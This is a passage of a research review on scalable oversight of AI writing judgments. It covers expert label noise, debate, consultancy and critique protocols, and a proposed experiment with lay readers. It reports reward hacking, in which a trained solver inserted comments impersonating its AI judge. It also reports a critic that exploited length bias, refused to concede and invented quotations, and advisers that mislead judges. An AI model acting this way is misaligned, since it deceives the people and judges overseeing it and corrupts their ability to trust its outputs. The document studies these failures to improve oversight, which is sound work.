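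Three professional annotators each compared 500 of the resulting stories with the untrained model's and preferred the new ones 70.5% of the time. All three agreed in 70.8% of cases, which implies a κ of about 0.53. They agreed more than many of the expert panels above, perhaps because the differences were easy to see. The annotators did not compare the new method with the fixed rubric, so the evidence that the new method works better than the rubric comes from AI judges.

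Those judges were not always consistent. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but scored them slightly lower on average when using a rubric (40.0 against 40.8). With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model still lost most comparisons with untrained models two to four times its size. The method can slow judge hacking and improve a weak writer, but these results don't show that its judge could recognize excellent fiction.

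### Laypeople who rely on such a judge

An AI judge may make the same mistakes as a layperson who uses it to help supervise a model's writing. In the imitation experiment, general readers tended to prefer text from prompted models, and GPT-4o prefers such text much more strongly. A reader who likes a polished paragraph and then sees an AI judge praise it will feel more confident, even though the judge's opinion adds little information.

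Suppose that a layperson and an AI judge each match the experts' verdict on 40% of pairs, close to GPT-4o's 38% on drafts and edits. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 16% of cases and both wrong in 36%, so when they agree, they are right only 31% of the time. If they share errors, they agree more often, and when they agree they are right up to 40% of the time, no better than either alone. Agreement between judges is a good sign only if each is right more often than not.

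The judge's explanations could make this worse. A layperson can check whether a paragraph contains a repeated word, but not whether an image is "resonant". If the writing model has learned from the judge's scores, its text will tend to have whatever the judge praises, and every explanation will seem to the layperson to fit. Training AI debaters to persuade a fixed judge carries a similar risk.

A reward model trained on professional edits would probably give better advice, but in a sandwiching experiment it would count as forbidden expert help. An experimenter could include it as a separate condition to measure how much it helps laypeople. The edits are more useful as part of the answer key, because they show where an expert saw a fault as well as which version the expert preferred.

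Laypeople may also notice more than their preferences suggest. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers compared ten prize-winning very short stories with GPT-4o's stories on the same premises, without knowing the source of each. They rated the AI stories as more kitschy, even when they liked them better. An overall vote would have rewarded those stories, but asking about kitsch revealed a fault readers could already see. Asking laypeople about particular faults might therefore improve their oversight even without AI assistance, provided someone has chosen the right faults to ask about.

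## Debate and AI assistance for judges who lack expertise

Questions about particular faults can help laypeople judge a story, but someone has to know which faults to ask about. An AI system could identify possible faults in each story, for example by telling the reader that the third paragraph repeats the first or that a simile makes no sense. The reader then has to decide whether the AI is right. Researchers have tried several procedures to make that decision easier.

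### Debate, consultancy and critique

Suppose a layperson has to decide which of two poems a panel of poets ranked higher. In a debate, the experimenter assigns each of two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, one poem to argue for. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. In each later round, each reads what the other wrote and replies. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, the layperson reads the whole exchange and picks a poem. Some versions also let the layperson ask questions between rounds.

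Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. They hoped it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater who makes a false claim faces an opponent with the same abilities and a reason to expose it. If honest arguments win more often as a result, training debaters to win should make them more honest.

Consultancy uses a single AI system, which argues for a randomly assigned poem and answers the judge's questions before the judge chooses. Researchers use it as a comparison because it resembles the worst case of RLHF, in which a persuasive system faces a judge who can't tell good answers from bad. It is easy to outperform, since a judge who believes every consultant will be right only half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it thinks is right, which is closer to how people ordinarily use an assistant.

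A critique is shorter than a debate. One system produces an answer or a poem, a second system states once what is right or wrong with it, and the judge decides.

### Debating a story the judge has not read

In the first successful experiment, people served as both debaters and judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 participants, including 12 members of a university debate team, to debate hard questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that Bowman and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed as genuine. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per round, of which up to 250 could be quotation.

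The judges stated a probability for each answer and could ask for another round. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Putting 80% on the correct answer costs 0.32 points and putting 20% on it costs 2.32, so a judge does best by reporting honest probabilities and stopping when another round is unlikely to help.

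Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence, and a more skilled consultant would probably be even better at this. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

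In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers made the AI systems more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model choose the most convincing. AI judges then became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Choosing arguments this way mildly optimizes against the judge, so the result is some evidence that debate resists judge hacking better than consultancy does.

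In both experiments, the debaters' quotations gave judges information they could not get any other way. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine sets of questions, including some in mathematics, coding and logic where judges saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every set. But it gave judges a clear advantage over answering without help only when the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judges. On the other sets, the gain was small or absent.

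The same study tested systems that chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were as likely to believe a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as one that had chosen the right one. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### What is hidden from a lay reader

Experts notice things in a poem or recording that laypeople miss, and pointing out one of these details could give a layperson new information, much as a quotation does. Debate might therefore help laypeople judge art, even though it helped little when judges had access to all the material, as they do when they can read the whole poem or replay the whole recording.

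Whether debate helps a layperson judge a performance depends on whether they can perceive a flaw once it is pointed out. A listener who is told that the pianist plays a wrong note at 1:42 can replay the passage, but this confirms the claim only if the note now sounds wrong to them. If it still sounds fine, they have only the AI's word for it. The same debate could therefore resemble the hidden-text experiments for one listener and consist entirely of unsupported claims for another.

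Laypeople also have their own preferences. Michael and colleagues' judges usually began near 50%, because nobody can guess what happens in an unfamiliar story. But a general reader who likes smooth, explicit prose may be confident about which passage is better before the debate begins. To bring this reader closer to the experts' view, an honest debater has to overturn that opinion as well as supply information.

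### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied people with firm opinions about COVID-19. They asked 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics whether specific claims were true. Together, the judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which copies of GPT-4o argued from scientific sources.

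Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both judges with mainstream views and sceptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63% to 56% in the mainstream group but raised it from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Judges believed consultants about 84% of the time when the consultants were right and about 63% of the time when they were wrong, so judges could partly tell the difference. But when judges held a correct opinion, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer talked them out of it about half the time.

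Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

The debaters in that study could cite sources the judges had not read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave debaters no text that the judges lacked and relied instead on the debaters' greater knowledge. The 507 human judges answered questions about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the judges began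 with a false belief about the subject as a whole. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will probably also give a wrong answer about 1970s policy on them.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 |
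| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Carro and colleagues, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The debate group's rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but its final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and someone tossing a coin would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The debate group also began ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. With groups of this size, the difference between their final accuracies, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, could easily be due to chance.

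Confidence-weighted voting, which gives more weight to answers that judges are surer of, did best. But individual judges in the sample used for voting were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, and combining their answers added only one to four percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the debate. Letting judges talk to one another before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

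Debate mostly did not help AI judges. When the researchers gave them no particular belief to hold, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the AI judges probably knew many of the facts already.

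When the researchers gave most members of some AI judge panels the same false belief, the majority vote preserved the error. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. General readers who share a liking for easy prose may fail in the same way, as the students who rated haiku did.

### When a single critique is enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps in some settings and not in others. One AI model wrote a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

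Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With one of these judges, the share of correct verdicts that involved independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Because the same two pairings lacked both a better critic and a judge that reliably checked its claims, we can't tell from this experiment how much each factor mattered.

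Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and adding a second round of argument changed very few verdicts. This is convenient for an experiment with human judges, because one critique takes much less time to read than a debate. Longer exchanges may still be useful for training AI systems, but the experiment did not test this.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that critiques could also help with writing, for instance by finding inconsistencies between sections, but they did not test this. Both of their conditions look harder to meet in fiction. GPT-4o usually disagreed with experts about edited drafts, so its critiques would often mislead a reader. An experimenter should therefore compare a critic's verdicts with the expert labels before showing its critiques to anyone. Even with a better critic, the second condition would not be met if the reader could not check its objections.

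Laypeople might do better with advisers who cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step, so that the judge can follow how they reached a shared answer. The weakest AI judges were 6.3% more accurate on average with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges were 3.7% and 2.8% less accurate. These figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Two advisers who both like polished AI prose would have little disagreement to resolve, and a reader might take their agreement as confirmation that they are right.

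### Training against the judge

A judge who is accurate in an experiment may become less accurate once a developer trains a model to win that judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate prevents this. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers.

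When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticize solutions, and the critic won whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

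That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the solver that trained alone and 77.3% for one that trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those two solvers ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)). The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

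The critic could also hack the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but may also have prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. Even with the limit, the critic rarely conceded late in training, although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations, which the judge often accepted as real.

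A judge can catch an invented quotation from a mathematical solution by looking at the solution, and can reject a false objection to a step by working through it. A critic trained on poems could call every metaphor strained, and a lay judge would have no similar way to check. Kenton and colleagues warn that tasks involving value judgments may differ from mathematics because persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones.

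Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how convincing wrong answers can become. Models solved school mathematics problems, judged their own answers and trained on the verdicts. Zhou limited the models' written reasoning to keep accuracy low. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers even when all three had to agree.

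The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. This works because a school mathematics problem has one correct answer, so the judge has reason to reject an answer that differs from its own. But a reader who first writes a poem on the same subject learns nothing from the fact that the other poem is different. Readers can still record which of two poems they prefer before hearing any advice, but that preference may contain the bias the advice was supposed to correct.

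### AI help with judgments of quality

If laypeople defer to an AI system's verdict, it may be better not to show it to them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) compared nine kinds of AI assistance for people checking the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. The AI fact-checker rated 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers therefore left these sentences to people and tested which kinds of assistance improved their ratings.

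Individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time on these sentences. Showing them the AI's search results and quotations from its sources raised this to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict produced no reliable gain, because people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Showing two opposing explanations side by side, a one-round debate, did not help either, and people given only the evidence did significantly better. Whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, people who saw the debate were about as accurate as those with no help, so they may have ignored the debate.

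Combining the AI's confident verdicts with a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who had become better at fact-checking, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Experimenters who use the same laypeople repeatedly should therefore keep an unassisted group throughout.

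*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied a task closer to judging art, rating the quality of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as the choice of examples, the visual design and the pace. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and could change their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and analysed 26 of these planted errors. They warned the raters that the assistant could be wrong but did not tell them about the altered scores.

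The raters noticed many of the errors anyway. In random pairs of one planted error and one correct AI score, they agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time. But although the raters knew about teaching, they clearly rejected only 44% of the planted errors, along with 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, rejecting 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

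On scores that the researchers had not altered, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's opinion. The real benefit may be smaller, because the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. The improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the reference comes only from the raters' own blind scores. Practice could also explain some of the change, since no group scored the videos a second time without AI help. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to κ), rose from 0.38 to 0.50. But everyone saw the same AI scores, which could have made their ratings more similar whether or not those scores were right.

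The AI's best contribution was to notice that a biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, a factual error that all 12 raters had missed. Viewers could also check the planted errors by watching the video, because Dong and colleagues excluded any that depended on outside knowledge or on which the raters had no clear consensus. The 44% rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of how often people would catch a false claim that a video is dull or a poem is moving.

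*CLIN* (2026) had Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude score short Persian literary texts, comment on one another's scores and revise their own. The discussion did not clearly improve their agreement with human ratings, and asking them for reasons did not help either. The models matched people less well on emotion and attractiveness than on more structured criteria. The study did not test whether the models' arguments would help a human reader.

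Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, used AI debate to train a small language model to write Chinese greetings. One AI system lists a greeting's strengths and another its weaknesses. A third weighs the two lists and gives a verdict, and a fourth checks the reasoning and can overrule it. Together, they correctly classified 87.6% of 2,000 greetings as good or bad. The researchers trained a reward model on the verdicts, then used it to further train the small model, which had already learned from examples. Human experts rated 94.6% of the resulting greetings for common occasions as excellent, compared with 90.0% before the reward training. Training with a single AI judge, improved by a different method, gave a similar result of 95.0%.

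The debate may not explain the 87.6%, because the system also retrieved successful greetings for comparison. A greeting counted as "good" if users had often clicked on it and copied it. Popularity is a sensible standard for a New Year message, but a system that predicts popularity could still choose the beginners' poems that crowd workers liked and magazine editors would have rejected.

### What a debater can point to

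A critic of a computer program can name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can run the program on that input. A debater arguing about a story's plot can quote a sentence showing that the supposed murderer died before the murder. In both cases, the judge can check the evidence, and once confirmed, it nearly settles the question.

Quoting a poem helps a lay judge less. Suppose that the last line of a regular poem about a funeral is one beat short. One debater says the poet lost control of the metre, and the other says the missing beat makes the reader feel the loss. Both quote the line, and the layperson can count the beats to confirm that one is missing, but not to decide whether the omission is a fault. The debate has narrowed a vague question about quality to a precise question about one line, but answering it still takes the literary judgment that the layperson is assumed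 to lack.

Some literary faults are easier to check. A reader can confirm that the tense changes without reason, or that a paragraph explains what the dialogue already made clear. Clichés can be partly checked because a program can count how often other stories use the same phrase. Following Jain and colleagues' result, an assistant could show a reader that count without adding a verdict. It would still influence the reader by choosing what to count. For example, it could deliberately try to bias the reader against a good story by listing the story's three familiar phrases and leaving out everything original.

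A debater has even less to point to in a wine, because a smell can't be cited like a line of text. The debater can only name an aroma and ask the taster to look for it. Naming it may be enough to make the taster smell it, just as listeners who expected different performances heard differences between identical recordings. A dishonest debater could exploit this by describing a fault that isn't there.

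Blind comparison offers some protection. If a debater claims that a glass smells of a planted compound, the experimenter can pour three unmarked glasses, two of the clean wine and one of the disputed wine, and ask the taster to find the odd one out. A taster who was guessing would get at least six of eight trials right only about 2% of the time, so that score would be good evidence that the taster can perceive a difference. Comparing the disputed wine with a glass to which the experimenter has added the compound would help show whether that difference is the one the debater named.

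A similar test is possible for a poem. A debater who says that a word spoils the rhythm can propose a replacement, and the reader can hear both versions in random order without knowing which is the original. If the reader reliably finds the new version smoother, the debater has identified a difference the reader can hear. The other debater can still argue that the poem should sound rough.

At that point a debater may appeal to authority and say that serious readers of poetry admire roughness. This could be true, and a layperson who believed it might match the expert label more often. But the layperson would be accepting testimony, as the judges in Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairings did, and a dishonest debater can make the same appeal. Such an appeal would also bring expert opinion into an experiment that is supposed to exclude it. Experimenters could easily ban quotations from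 critics, but they would struggle to remove what the debaters learned from critics during training, which is probably the source of much of what they can say about a poem.

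## How the domains compare, and how to run the missing experiment

Expert labels are useful only if experts repeat their verdicts and agree with each other, laypeople do worse, and the standard is more than fashion. The table rates each domain on these conditions. In the table, r is the correlation between two experts' scores and can't be compared directly with κ.

| | Experts repeat their verdicts | Experts agree | Laypeople do worse | More than fashion |
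|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine scores | About one judge in ten | r = 0.3 to 0.7 | Unclear | Weak evidence |
| Music performance | No test found | r = 0.50 | Slightly, on tuning | Tuning only |
| Chess comments | No test found | κ = 0.24 on relevance | No test found | Facts only |
| Poems | No test found | r = 0.33 | Yes | No evidence |
| Short stories | No test found | r = 0.55 | Slightly, if pooled | No evidence |
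| Imitations of authors | No test found | κ = 0.41 | By 30 points | Likeness only |
| Edits of AI prose | No test found | r = 0.26 | No test found | No evidence |

Wine judges look the least reliable partly because wine is the only one of these fields where researchers have properly tested whether judges give the same verdict twice. Poets and music professors might do just as badly on the same kind of test.

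Some tasks are better tests than their domain as a whole. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste when the task is to name a grape, find the glass with a planted compound, hear an altered note or choose a chess move that strong players agree on. For these tasks, the experimenter mainly has to confirm that experts succeed where laypeople fail.

Among tasks that do involve taste, short stories leave little room for assistance, because pooling many lay ratings already brings them close to the experts' ratings. Nobody seems to have measured how laypeople judge edits. Laypeople and experts clearly differ on both poems and imitations. The evidence is better for imitations, because the two groups also disagreed in a separate task where they could compare the texts with the author's own passage. Imitated prose excerpts therefore seem the best place to start.

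### An experiment nobody appears to have run

No published experiment appears to have shown laypeople debates or critiques about artistic quality and then compared their choices with those of experts. Carro and colleagues used a similar method, but their questions had factual answers.

A first version could use 300 pairs of prose excerpts, each about 300 words. Both excerpts in a pair would follow the same unpublished outline and be equal in length. AI would write both, so that experts couldn't choose by spotting the human-written one. Some pairs could compare a prompted model's excerpt with a fine-tuned model's, and others could compare two excerpts from the same model.

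Six experts would choose the better-written excerpt in each pair, working alone and without knowing the sources. Three could be writers from American MFA programmes and three editors trained elsewhere. The answer key would include only pairs on which all six agree. Each expert would also see some pairs again several weeks later with the order reversed, which would start to fill the empty column in the table. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $75 for ten quality comparisons, so 1,800 verdicts would cost $13,500 at the same rate.

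The experimenter would then randomly assign general readers to four groups. Everyone would choose an excerpt after reading the pair, and choose again after the group's procedure:

- Unaided readers reread the two excerpts.
- In the consultancy group, an AI system argues for one excerpt and answers the reader's questions.
- In the critique group, an AI system makes a single statement of up to 150 words in favour of one excerpt.
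- In the debate group, two copies of the same system argue for opposite excerpts over three rounds, using no more words in total than the consultant.

A random draw would put the consultant or critic on the wrong side half the time.

The experimenter should first check that the advising model's own choices match the experts' more often than laypeople's do, as *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends for each new kind of material. Otherwise the model will probably argue badly for the right side.

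The wrong side also needs a competent advocate, because otherwise a judge can pick the better-argued side without understanding the question. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes a project in which people who could not program judged coding questions with help from AI arguments. The team dropped it after two pilots, mainly because the models argued poorly for wrong answers. This may be less of a problem with prose, where a critic can usually find something to praise in either passage.

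Each pair should also have several critiques from different runs of the model, with each reader seeing only one. If everyone reads the same critique, one bad argument could mislead the whole group. In a study too small to prove much, reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given ratings implying 3, 6, 6 and 8.

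*Artificial sandwiching* discusses a cheaper trial that uses only AI models, with a weak model in place of the non-expert. Such a trial could help refine the instructions. It would be poor evidence about people, because in Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate helped human judges more than it helped most of the AI judges.

### Telling learning from deference

If general readers start out preferring the wrong excerpts, bad assistance can appear to help them. Suppose they match the experts on 40% of pairs unaided. If they then believe a consultant who is right half the time, they will match the experts on 50%, a gain of ten points without any better judgment. Debate can have the same effect. Carro and colleagues' debate group began at 41.3%, and more than half of its improvement would have happened if the judges had merely chosen at random after the debate. Assistance should therefore count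 as successful only if readers end up clearly above 50% as well as above the unaided group. In the consultancy and critique groups, success should also require that readers believe the adviser more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

The experimenter can test whether readers have learned anything general by giving them ten pairs with help and then ten new pairs without it. The experimenter would not tell any reader which answers were right. The unaided group would judge the same twenty pairs, which controls for practice.

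Carro and colleagues tried something similar. Some of their judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time (95% interval 49% to 67%), so they may have been guessing. The task also made transfer fairly easy, because a judge who had learned that supersonic airliners once flew could work out the answers to several other questions about them. A reader judging prose would find few facts of that kind, and at best might learn to ask whether a simile adds anything.

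Readers whose gain disappears without help weren't necessarily deferring to the adviser, since its critique may have pointed out a contradiction that occurs in only one excerpt. The trials with an adviser on the wrong side are a better test of deference, because readers who check what the adviser says will reject more of its bad arguments. A lasting gain could also be misleading if readers have only learned to count clichés, so some of the new pairs should be ones where the experts preferred the excerpt with more clichés.

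Readers should also state how confident they are. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%.

### How noisy labels limit the result

Experts make mistakes, so a lay judge who disagrees with them is sometimes right. According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, κ is hard to interpret as the precision of a single verdict. That interpretation requires assumptions about how experts err.

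The simplest assumption is that every expert picks the truly better excerpt with the same probability q, and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If both answers are equally common, κ is twice this probability minus 1, which simplifies to (2q − 1)². Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √κ) / 2

The trained readers' κ of 0.41 on prompted text gives q = 0.82. The majority of three such experts is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 91%.

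Even a perfect lay judge would then score only 91% against the panel. If a judge's true accuracy is a and the panel's is L, the judge's measured accuracy is

aL + (1 − a)(1 − L)

True accuracies of 55% and 65% would appear as 54.1% and 62.4%, so a ten-point improvement would shrink to about eight.

The calculation fails badly if the experts share a bias. Squaring 2q − 1 removes its sign, so experts who are each right only 18% of the time also have a κ of 0.41. The majority of three would then be right about 9% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse. The formula assumes that experts are better than chance, which their agreement can't confirm.

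It also fails if some pairs are much harder than others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling errors as depending on both the item and the person judging it. In an extreme case, experts are always right on 41% of the pairs and guess on the rest. Their κ is again 0.41, but a single expert is right only 70.5% of the time. A majority vote of three experts is no more accurate, because the majority of three guesses is right no more often than a single guess.

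It would be worth having nine experts judge a small pilot set, to find out whether all pairs are equally hard or experts know some answers and guess the others. Nine experts would be unanimous on about 17% of pairs in the first case and about 41% in the second. Three experts wouldn't be enough, because they would be unanimous on about 56% of pairs in either case.

The hardest pairs may have no right answer. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) argues that creative professionals often disagree because their taste or intentions differ, and that researchers shouldn't always treat such disagreement as error. An experimenter should leave pairs with no right answer out of the answer key and report how many there were.

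Requiring six experts to agree does this fairly well. If all pairs are equally hard, it keeps about 30% of them, and nearly every label is right. If experts guess on the hard pairs, it keeps about 43%, and 98% of the labels are right. So 300 pairs should leave between 90 and 130. The number could be lower, because the κ of 0.41 comes from comparisons of human text with AI text, and experts may agree less about two AI texts. Requiring agreement also doesn't remove a bias that all six experts share.

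A smaller problem is that κ depends on how common each answer is, which *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) discusses. In the imitation experiment, trained readers chose the human text 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on 61% of pairs, so a κ of 0.41 corresponds to raw agreement of about 77%. Each reader would then be right about 87% of the time, compared with 82% if both answers were equally common.

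Noisy labels also distort measurements of confidence. A lay judge who is 90% sure and right 90% of the time would score only 83% against the panel of three, and so would look overconfident. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that neither a larger sample nor a majority vote generally removes this kind of bias.

### Choosing between two texts or scoring each one

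Experts could score each excerpt against a rubric instead of comparing excerpts. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 51 lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each of 30 legal tasks, with prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, such as precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored them on a rubric that legal experts had written for that task.

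The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of pairwise comparisons. That answer scored higher on the rubric only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. The lawyers' pooled pairwise choices on each task put the three levels in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for the pooled rubric scores.

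Pooling explains how choices that are right two thirds of the time can produce the accurate ranking. Any two levels on a task were compared by 17 judgments on average. If 17 judgments are independent and each has a 66.9% chance of being right, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubric much less because the rubric barely separated the levels. The two answers received the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria.

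Two lawyers favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, which gives a κ of about 0.11. If their errors were independent, this rate of agreement would imply that each was right 66% of the time, close to the observed 66.9%. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the lawyers shared no bias.

But the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's share of the choices fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent answer's original margin above 50%.

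Some of this may be reasonable, because a longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis, and the new versions may have differed in more than length. But the lawyers' agreement could not have shown whether they were responding to quality or to length, and accuracy on this test can't show it for an AI judge either. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level 89% of the time, far more often than the lawyers, but a program that always chose the longer answer would have scored even higher.

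Experience didn't help lawyers recover the intended order. Those with up to three years of practice chose the higher level 75% of the time, and those with at least 20 years chose it 56% of the time. There were three lawyers in the first group and seven in the second, so the difference may be due to chance. It could also mean that the most senior lawyers were the least impressed by what the researchers had defined as excellence.

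*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, argues that the study put rubrics at an unfair disadvantage. Prompting raised or lowered all six qualities together, but real answers differ in which issues they cover, which is what a rubric is designed to record. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers either. The review also cites a study of US law exams in which a pairwise judge given the rubric did as well as ordinary rubric scoring. Yang and colleagues did find a similar advantage for pairwise choice when the six qualities varied separately, but only with AI graders.

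Pairwise choice is the better method for the prose experiment because it is quicker and doesn't require anyone to list in advance what makes prose good. After each choice, experts could mark the sentences that decided it, to keep some of the detail a rubric provides. The lawyers' results are also the reason to make the two excerpts equal in length.

### How many judgments the experiment needs

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. To tell an accuracy of 55% from one of 65%, each group then needs about

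(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.10² ≈ 373

independent judgments, or roughly 375. Errors in the answer key increase this number. With κ = 0.41 and independent errors, the requirements are:

| Answer key | Measured accuracies | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 55.0% and 65.0% | 375 |
| Majority of three experts | 54.1% and 62.4% | 550 |
| One expert | 53.2% and 59.6% | 940 |

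Hiring more experts can thus save a good deal of money on lay judges, especially with four groups.

These numbers assume that every judgment is independent. If each reader judges ten pairs, that reader's judgments will be correlated, because some readers are consistently better than others. With a correlation of 0.05, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, from 375 to about 545, or 55 readers per group. Help may also work on some pairs and fail on others, so having ten readers judge each of 100 pairs is more informative than having 100 readers judge each of ten pairs.

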